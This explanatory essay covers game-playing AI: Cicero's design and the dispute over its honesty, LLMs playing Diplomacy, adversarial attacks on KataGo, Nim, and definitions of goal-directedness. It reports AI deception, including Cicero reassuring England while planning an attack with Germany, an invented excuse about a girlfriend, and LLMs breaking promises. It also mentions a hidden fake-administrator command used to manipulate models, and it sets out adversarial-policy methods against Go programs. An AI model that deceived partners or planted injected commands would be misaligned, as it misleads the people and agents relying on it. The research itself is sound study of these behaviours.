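Suppose people choose one order 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 and about 0.54 (0.2 × e), so the second order gets a probability of about 40%. With λ = 0.25, its weight is about 10.9 (0.2 × e⁴) and its probability is about 93%. When λ is very large, the probabilities nearly match the human frequencies, which have almost no effect when λ is close to zero.

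The rule maximises expected value minus λ times the KL distance from τ, Cicero's reference policy, which is based on human play. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, has a similar term that keeps it near a reference policy, but that policy doesn't come from people. Since the value of an order depends on what everyone else does, Cicero applies the rule to the players repeatedly and averages the results.

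Cicero used a much smaller λ, 0.003, to choose its own orders than to predict other people's, so how likely a human was to make a move hardly affected its choice. If the imitation model rates keeping an agreement as 100 times more likely than breaking it, that adds only 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, in favor of keeping it. Cicero would break the agreement for an expected gain of about 1.4 percentage points of the game's total score. Its value function takes in the board and past moves but not the messages, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its dialogue might affect relationships over the rest of the game. The calculation therefore included no direct penalty for losing an ally's trust.

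The value function came from self-play with the same human anchor. In simulated games against six imitation programs, Cicero averaged 32.0% of the score, compared with 25.8% when Brown and colleagues replaced that function with one trained only on human games. An anchored program can still use unfamiliar strategies. Experienced players usually treat Germany as an army power, but Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version without conversation, often played it as a naval power. Dharna and colleagues report this observation from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero.

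### From plans to messages

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters and learned from about 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. It didn't choose the strategy. During each negotiation period, the program went through these steps:

1. For each other player, an imitation model read the board and Cicero's conversation with that player and estimated which orders a human would give.
2. The planner adjusted these predictions with the rule above, then chose the orders that did best against them.
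3. To write to a player, Cicero selected a pair of intended moves, which the paper calls intents. One was its own planned orders. The other was the set of orders it would most like the recipient to give, out of those the recipient might plausibly choose.
4. The language model wrote candidate messages to fit the intents.
5. Filters removed bad candidates, and Cicero sent one of the rest.
6. Whenever it sent or received a message, it planned again. At the end of the turn, it played its latest plan.

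Step 4 works only if the language model has learned how messages relate to moves, but human players lie about their moves. The team used a separate model to label every training message with the orders it implied. They trained this labelling model on human games after removing the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. To find those turns, they calculated how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". In a test on 194 messages, the final labels contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

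Sixteen classifiers screened Cicero's candidate messages for nonsense and together rejected about half of them in live games. Another filter screened for messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. In testing, it caught 65% of them but also rejected 24% of the other messages. A third kind of filter estimated how each candidate would change the recipient's orders. When the choice mattered enough, it dropped the three of eight candidates that were worst for Cicero's position, including those that would give away an attack.

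Much of this structure is specific to Diplomacy. Axios' *Two new AI systems beat humans at complex games* (2022) cites the researcher Gary Marcus, who saw Cicero as more classical AI than programs such as DeepNash, which learned entirely from self-play.

### The league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It averaged 25.8% of the score, about 1.8 times the 14.3% that each of the seven players would get from an equal split. Meta emphasised that Cicero's score was more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. That comparison makes the result look better than it was, because when one player takes 25.8%, the other six must average (100 − 25.8)/6, or 12.4%.

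Cicero's ranking is more informative. It came fourth of the 46 participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. But one person's average score was 35.1% over 11 games, well ahead of Cicero's, and the league wasn't a contest among the world's best players. These results are good evidence that Cicero played at a strong human level, but they don't show that it was superhuman.

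The conditions may have helped Cicero. Negotiations were short, which suits a program that can hold six conversations at once, and Cicero used a separate machine for each. The players also didn't know that a program was in their game. Brown and colleagues withheld this partly because some people in earlier experiments without dialogue had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. In a game with seven players, a program that everyone distrusts could lose to a coalition even if it plays well.

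For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people knew they were playing with at least one program, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Cicero won 20 of the games. The researchers call this strong evidence of superhuman strategy, but copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. On the simplest assumptions, equally good players would produce 20 or more Cicero wins about 1% of the time. The result shows that Cicero was better than these players, whom the researchers recruited from Diplomacy forums, and that it could win when people knew a program was playing.

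### How much the talking mattered

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of Cicero's tactics and its persuasion. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, they let three copies exchange messages and silenced the other four. The most helpful kind of communication added 0.2 supply centres, with a range that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

This shows that Cicero didn't need conversation to beat itself, but it may still need it against people. In simulations by Brown and colleagues, the effect of messages depended heavily on the opponent. Against six imitation programs, Cicero's score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% when it couldn't send messages. With about four times as many messages as usual, its score rose to 50.4%, largely because the imitation programs treated frequent messages as a sign of friendship. Neither Cicero itself nor the imitation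 programs are a good substitute for human opponents.

In the games with people, players entered their planned orders before negotiating. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted it and had not already planned to. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move and then ordered something else.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
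|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Distrust of a program, rather than weak arguments, may explain some of that gap, because players became fairly good at identifying Cicero as a game went on. They also marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans, although Cicero broke fewer commitments than humans did.

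Human players also lied to Cicero more than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 273 deliberate lies to Cicero (3.7%) and 45 to other humans (0.6%), but both percentages are shares of all the messages people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of player, they are about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller relative difference but still a clear one. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they expected it not to hold grudges.

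### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, went further, saying it would "never intentionally backstab".

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game records and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that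 it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition doesn't require the program to have beliefs or goals. By this standard the North Sea episode looks like deception, since England was misled and Cicero gained from it. But a few episodes can't show how often Cicero deceived other players. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that it broke commitments about half as often as people did.

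That finding doesn't settle the dispute either. About half of the broken commitments their software flagged were false positives. The software also compares individual moves, so it misses cases where a player agrees to an alliance and later attacks, the kind of betrayal Park and colleagues describe. "Largely honest" seems fair compared with human Diplomacy players. The claim about never backstabbing is much harder to defend, because Cicero did attack players who had reason to think it was their ally.

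### What lying requires of a program that replans

Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. Cicero had no general store of beliefs to compare with its messages, but it did have a plan each time it wrote. A message that contradicted that plan, chosen because it would mislead the recipient, would be close to an ordinary lie.

Many broken promises accurately describe the player's plan when they are made. For example, Cicero might have planned to support Italy, said so, and then changed its plan after receiving an offer from Austria. It had no rule requiring it to keep earlier promises or to warn Italy. Italy could still reasonably expect Cicero to give its promise some weight after a better offer came along.

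Cicero's promises about later turns were even less connected to its planning. Its planner covered only the current turn, and an imitation model supplied the intended moves for future turns, so a message about next year could reflect what people tend to say in that position, including people who were about to betray someone. The excuse about the girlfriend probably came from imitation too. Brown and colleagues knew that the language model invented details about personal life and website problems, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

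The filter that estimated a message's effect on the recipient is the best candidate for something like an intention to mislead. Suppose Cicero planned to attack England. Messages revealing the attack would score badly, so the filter would tend to remove them, while a friendly message might keep England's fleet out of the way. The check for contradictions missed about a third of the messages it should have caught, so Cicero could send a false reassurance partly because of its expected effect on England, although no component was designed to lie.

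Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea episode, because Cicero had already planned the attack with Germany when it reassured England. The order of the messages supports this argument, but it doesn't show which part of the program produced the reassurance, since a promise to help if someone invades may concern a later turn. Comparing each message with the plan Cicero held when it wrote it would help answer this. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded those plans, but used them to measure persuasion and compared promises only with the final orders.

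Cicero's developers also had a strategic reason to want honest messages. Zijlstra explained that Cicero's messages generally matched its plans because lying in Diplomacy has a downside. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses the same value estimates, taken from a Cicero model, to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive for the player who receives them.

### General-purpose language models

*DipLLM* (2025) took a language model that wasn't designed for Diplomacy and trained it further to play the version without conversation. In games where it played one power against six copies of another program, DipLLM averaged 23.0% of the score, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. Its opponents included Cicero. But all the programs played without search, which Cicero had used in the league, so the result doesn't show that DipLLM was better than the league version.

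*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the full game with no extra training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and gives the models three rounds of negotiation before each set of orders. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. A model's score is the sum of the year it survived until, its number of supply centres and, if it won, the number of years left before the 1925 limit.

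Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best. With conversation, o3 led Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Its 3.1-point lead without conversation is less likely to be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. That is possible, but one comparison between two models is weak evidence.

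The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, even though the prompt listed the legal ones. Prompt wording also made a large difference. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the basic instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions that urged it to attack. A low score may therefore reflect a cautious prompt as much as a lack of strategic ability.

The study also measured how often four models broke their promises, using GPT-4o to find the promises and judge whether the next orders kept them.

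| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These rates count broken commitments per promise, so they aren't directly comparable to Cicero's much lower 0.76%, which counts them per message. They also include failures to act, so a model that tried to support an ally but wrote an invalid order might appear to have betrayed it. Duffy and colleagues see the pattern as a sign that models understand which promises would put them at a disadvantage if kept. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that a promise of neutrality only requires a player to leave someone alone, while a promise of support requires a particular correct order.

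In a separate test, a model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve its relations with six hostile powers, all played by Mistral Small. The model did better when told to lie or apologise than when told to appeal to reason, fairness or empathy. Lying succeeded 11% of the time. Hiding a fake administrator's command in the message succeeded 31% of the time, but this tactic exploits a weakness of language models and has no equivalent in ordinary Diplomacy.

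No people played in Duffy and colleagues' games, so we can't tell from the scores how these models would rank among human players, where Cicero reached the top 10%. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) does compare models with people, but by classifying the tactics in their messages and relating those tactics to success in the game. Matches against experienced players who know which opponents are programs would be a better test of whether a general-purpose model can win their trust.

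## How expert-level programs lose to weak players

A match or a rating measures average strength, meaning how well a program does against the opponents it happened to meet. If a program wins 1,000 games in a row against strong players, we can be fairly confident that similar players would beat it in fewer than 0.3% of games. But we can't infer from that record how badly it would do against someone who plays differently. Exploitability measures worst-case strength, meaning how well the program does against the opponent best suited to beat it. For Go, researchers can only estimate this, by training an opponent to look for weaknesses. The best result such an opponent achieves is a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

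### Anti-computer tactics

People looked for weaknesses in programs long before anyone trained a network to do it. A chess program that searches ten moves ahead will miss a threat that takes fifteen, unless its evaluation function detects it. Players therefore tried slow plans and kept the position complicated, since exchanging pieces lets a program search further ahead. In 1997 Kasparov chose unusual openings so that Deep Blue couldn't rely on its library of prepared moves, but this backfired because he also gave up his own style of play.

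Monte Carlo programs have roughly the opposite weakness. They are good at slow plans but can miss a narrow trap, as AlphaGo did with Lee Sedol's move 78. Tactics like these mainly helped players already nearly as strong as the program. The later attack on KataGo required much less skill.

### Training an attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat one fixed version of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. Their method resembled AlphaZero's, with three changes:

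- The attacker played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- Its search used KataGo's network, not its own, to predict KataGo's replies.
- It began with a random network against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, though it was trained with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker got KataGo to pass too early. The attacker had left stones in KataGo's territory that human players would agree to remove, but under the computer rules those stones stopped the territory from counting. This is close to a technicality, and a modest amount of search prevented it. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and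 trained a second attacker with 14% as much computation as KataGo.

The second attack works through ordinary captures. In Go, connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. The attacker starts with a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a loop. Over the next hundred or so moves, the attacker surrounds the loop from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the loop. Wang and colleagues analysed one game in detail and thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found the move that would have saved the loop.

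More search helped KataGo, but not enough.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already far stronger than any human at 4,096 simulations per move, and running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The team also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move. Even with a billion simulations, it failed to find the saving move in any of them.

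The attacker ranked at about the level of a novice in more than 2,300 games on the online Go server KGS, and a novice on the research team beat it. The results form a rock-paper-scissors pattern that a rating can't represent: KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and beginners can beat the attacker.

People can also carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and, according to the paper, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, whereas Shin Jin-seo received two in his 2026 match.

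The attack works on other programs too. Without retraining, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates probably understate the weakness, because the attacker still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Human players have used the method to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

The loop seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the loop without affecting the best next moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that information travels around the loop inside the network, which can't detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and treat the group as very safe.

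### Three attempted defences

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of its games, at first 0.08%, started from positions containing these loops. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions that used search. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the defended program at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. One trained KataGo and an attacker in turn, each against the other's latest version, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new attackers against each defence.

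| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions in training (December 2023 version) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Loop positions in training (December 2023 version) | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Loop positions in training (May 2024 version) | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Loop, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Loop, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
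| Nine-round arms race | Loop, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

Repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers partly worked. After each round, KataGo beat the attacker it had just trained against more than 95% of the time, and one new attack won only 4% of its games once the program searched more. But the attacker from the last round still won 42% of its games at 65,536 simulations. It had changed the shape of the small group inside the loop, which people consider a subtle change that makes the attack no harder to defend against.

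The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the cause of the weakness. The new program played at roughly the level of top professionals when it used 32,768 simulations per move. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the new program at 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that always plays a copy of itself has little reason to explore the positions the attacker exploits.

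They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, or using an equilibrium-seeking method such as DeepNash's. Results from other games are only partly encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of two population methods in a two-player fighting game, one of them a league like AlphaStar's. Both produced programs that were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. But a newly trained opponent eventually beat every program more than half the time, and people could win fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. OpenAI Five, which trained partly against its own older versions, also lost to a few public teams.

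Another suggestion is to find attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method called MADRID, which searches for situations that a program handles badly without training an attacker. This could reduce the computation needed, but finding weaknesses doesn't guarantee that training will remove them. The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the current version can still lose this way.

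### Nim

In Go, nobody knows the best move in most positions, so it is hard to tell how much a program has failed to learn. This is easier to tell in Nim, because Charles Bouton published a complete solution to the game in 1901. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the best move, write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

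| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The nim-sum has a 1 in every column with an odd number of ones and a 0 in the others. Here it is 1001, or 9. A player wins by always leaving a nim-sum of zero, which in this position means taking the whole heap of 9. The columns then contain 0, 2, 2 and 4 ones. Any reply changes one heap, so it makes at least one column odd, and the first player can then make them all even again. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the first player takes the last counter.

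In *Impartial Games* (2022; published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on this game and on larger versions with added heaps of 11 and 13. They checked its networks against the exact solution.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy at telling won from lost positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% |
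| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

With seven heaps, the policy network also picked winning moves barely more often than chance. Nim with seven heaps has far fewer positions than chess or Go, but it is difficult because the winner depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Someone who sees most of a chess board can usually guess who is winning, whereas hiding one Nim heap can make the rest of the board useless for predicting the winner. A neural network usually improves by finding partial clues and refining them, and parity provides almost none.

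This also undermines self-play, which relies on the network and the search improving each other. If the value network's estimates are no better than guesses, the search gives the network little useful training data except near the end of the game.

Search can't always make up for a bad policy network. In Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the nim-sum is 11 and the only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9. The trained network assigned a 97.4% probability to taking 8 instead. As a result, the search visited the winning move only about nine times in more than 4 million simulations.

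The program's rating against its earlier versions still rose during training, although with seven heaps it levelled off. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in any position. A champion can steer the game towards positions it plays well, so an attacker has to steer it towards positions the champion plays badly.

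Two further experiments tested whether parity was the cause. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that stored a separate entry for every position, the program picked winning moves about twice as accurately on five heaps. They also tried a version in which each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy in that version is to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training. The table result is the stronger evidence, because the restricted version is much easier in every respect. The networks were also small, and the program used at most 100 simulations per move in training, compared with AlphaZero's 800. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim.

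### Missing concepts or gaps in training

These failures might mean that the programs lack concepts that people have, such as a loop of stones or an odd number. If so, the failures should share a theme, appear in programs that different teams trained, and persist after training on examples, because a program without the concept would treat each variation as new. The failures might instead be gaps that any finite training leaves, in people as well as programs. In that case, they should be scattered, differ between programs, and disappear with practice on the relevant positions.

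The pass trick seems to exploit a gap in what KataGo had learned. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% in positions where it won 1.2% of the time. The attacker's own network, which had encountered many such positions, predicted the results almost exactly, so a network of this kind can evidently learn to judge them. Wang and colleagues also found that attackers trained against one version of KataGo did worse against another, which suggests that some weaknesses are specific to a version.

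The loop attack fits the missing-concept explanation better. It works on programs from several teams and on two kinds of network, and nine rounds of practice didn't stop it. A person who understands one example can handle the variations. However, an attacker looks for variations that still work, so its success doesn't show how many the defended program gets wrong. The two explanations are compatible, since loops are rare in normal games and self-play may have taught KataGo little about the concept.

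In Nim, a lack of practice can't be the whole explanation. Every seven-heap game begins from the same position, but the trained network gave nearly equal probabilities to all the opening moves. Few people would discover the nim-sum just by playing either. Their advantage is that someone can explain the rule to them. Programmers can sometimes do the equivalent for a program. Go programs struggle with "ladders", long diagonal chases that beginners learn to read early on. Wu was able to solve this by giving KataGo a separate hand-written ladder calculation only because he already knew what was missing.

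We don't know whether the best human players have blind spots as serious as KataGo's, because nobody can train an attacker against a person over millions of games while the person stays the same. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so the same attack can work repeatedly. A professional who lost a large loop of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game.

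## What it means for a program to have a goal

KataGo's moves usually improve its chances of winning, but it is less clear whether winning is its goal. Its search contains a formula for the value of each result, but a thermostat also has a target temperature, and few people would say it wants a warm room. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to decide whether a system has a goal. They mostly agree about programs that look ahead, but disagree about systems that play well without looking ahead.

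### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent taking the physical stance would use the laws of physics to trace what happens in the electronics. An opponent taking the design stance would follow the program's instructions, assuming that they run as designed. Both would work in principle, but even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict in either way. An opponent does better by working out the best move, given the rules and the position, and assuming that the computer will play it. This is the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals and acted rationally on them.

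For Dennett, something is an intentional system only in relation to a person trying to predict it. He thought it made no difference whether we call the computer's stored information "beliefs", because we would predict the same moves either way. The same person can also take the design stance when rewriting the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine, without contradiction.

Predicting a program's moves from the intentional stance means assuming that it plays well, so the predictions fail where the program has a weakness. Someone who took this stance towards KataGo would wrongly expect it to rescue a threatened loop of stones. The attacking program that beat KataGo predicted its replies by running KataGo's own network, which amounts to taking the design stance.

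### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and as an agent by giving a goal that it tries to achieve. If both kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed actions, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions. Each is a weighted average over many possible descriptions. In the most general version, every extra bit in a description halves its weight, so simple explanations count for more.

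They tested the method on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the object's last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 10^14 different rules. In the agent descriptions, the object headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one. Another object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one. A system can therefore count as an agent even if it pursues its goal inefficiently.

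### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. Suppose an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse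 switches to going left, it passes the test.

The same kind of experiment can show whether a system values something for its own sake or only as a means to something else. A mouse that wants cheese will adapt to changes in the ice, because the ice affects where the mouse ends up. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, which would show that it valued its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

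Whether something counts as an agent also depends on what we include in the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep operating the same way, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't once its weights stop changing.

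### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced this yes-or-no test with a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing uniformly among its options. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log₂ π_β(a) − log₂(1/n))].

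The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of options at each one, and E is the average over what the system actually does. π_β(a) is the predicted probability of action a, and it is proportional to exp(β × Q(a)). Q(a) is how well the action serves the goal. A β of zero predicts random choices, and a very large β predicts that the system always chooses the best option. The measure uses whichever β predicts best, so it doesn't assume that the system is good at achieving its goal. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, while base 2 gives the answer in bits.

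Suppose a system has two options and chooses the one that serves the goal 90% of the time. If that option is worth +1 and the other −1, the best β is about 1.1, which predicts the same 90%. The measure is then

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits per decision.

A system that always chose the goal-serving option would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. One that chose the goal-serving option only 10% of the time would also score 0.53, because β can be negative. Under this measure, a system that reliably works against a goal is as goal-directed as one that reliably works for it.

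The scale depends on the number of options. In a chess position with 35 legal moves and only one that wins, a program that always finds that move scores log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits.

A program's score on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well a goal predicts the program's actions, depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Suppose a chess program always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order. The goal of playing in alphabetical order predicts its moves perfectly, so the program would get the maximum score for that goal. The researcher can rule out such trivial goals only by defining goals in terms of outcomes, such as the result of the game, rather than the actions themselves.

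### Four hard cases

The table applies each account to four systems. Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat and AlphaGo's policy network, and Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat and trained policies. Most of the other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| System | Dennett | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only just | Borderline | No | Yes, up to 1 bit per decision |
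| Table of perfect endgame moves | Yes, for someone who can't consult the table | Probably an agent | No | Yes |
| Policy network without search | Yes | Agent | No | Yes, in familiar positions |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | Agent | Partly | Yes, in familiar positions |

The accounts differ on the thermostat because they compare the goal with different alternatives. Orseau and colleagues compare it with the simplest mechanical rule. "If it's cold, heat" is about as short as "keep the room near 20 degrees", so neither description is better. MEG compares the goal with a coin toss, so a thermostat that always switches correctly scores the full 1 bit, more than the system above that serves its goal 90% of the time.

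A mechanical description that lists every move in a table of perfect endgame moves is long, while "it plays perfectly" is very short. But a short program can also generate the whole table, and that program counts as a mechanical description. Orseau and colleagues recognise that a short program can imitate any agent in this way, and they consider penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. The table clearly counts as an agent only with such a penalty. Its MEG score varies by position. It scores about 4.3 bits when one of 20 legal moves wins, but only 2 bits when five of the 20 win, because the goal of winning doesn't predict which of the five it will play.

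Orseau and colleagues think there is strong reason to take the intentional stance toward AlphaGo's policy network, even without search. Their reason is that a mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while its goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state.

The stone game shows why Kenton and colleagues reach a different answer. With five stones and the usual rule that whoever takes the last one wins, the best first move is to take two. If the rule changes so that whoever takes the last stone loses, the best first move is to take one, leaving four, from which the opponent can't win. A program using a table built for the old rule would still take two, and so would a trained policy network unless someone retrained it. A program that searches to the end of the game under the new rule would take one immediately.

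AlphaZero falls in between. If its programmers gave its search a new rule for who wins at chess, it would adapt in positions where the search could reach the end of the game. Early in the game it would mostly play as before, because its search would stop at positions that its network had learned to evaluate under the old rule.

A program can search and still fail the test. MuZero searches using a learned model of the game, and changing the real rules wouldn't change that model. MuZero would keep taking two stones until further training corrected the model.

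The two kinds of account are useful for different purposes, although it seems odd to call a few lines of code that search the stone game goal-directed while denying that a policy network that beats strong Go players is. To predict a program's next move in an ordinary game, it is enough that assuming it aims to win has predicted its moves so far, but predicting what it will do after a rule change requires knowing whether it would adapt. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions where someone measures it, and suggest also measuring it after deliberate changes, as Kenton and colleagues do. They also criticise the earlier test because its results for the same causal model can depend on how the researcher labels the variables.

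### Winning and winning by more

Even when a program clearly has a goal, it can be hard to tell which one. AlphaGo valued only winning, which is why it sometimes gave away points when it was ahead, but KataGo also values the margin. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the value of a finished game as

±1 + c × f((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, x is the final margin in points, x₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins, b is the width of the board, and f is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The constant c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that.

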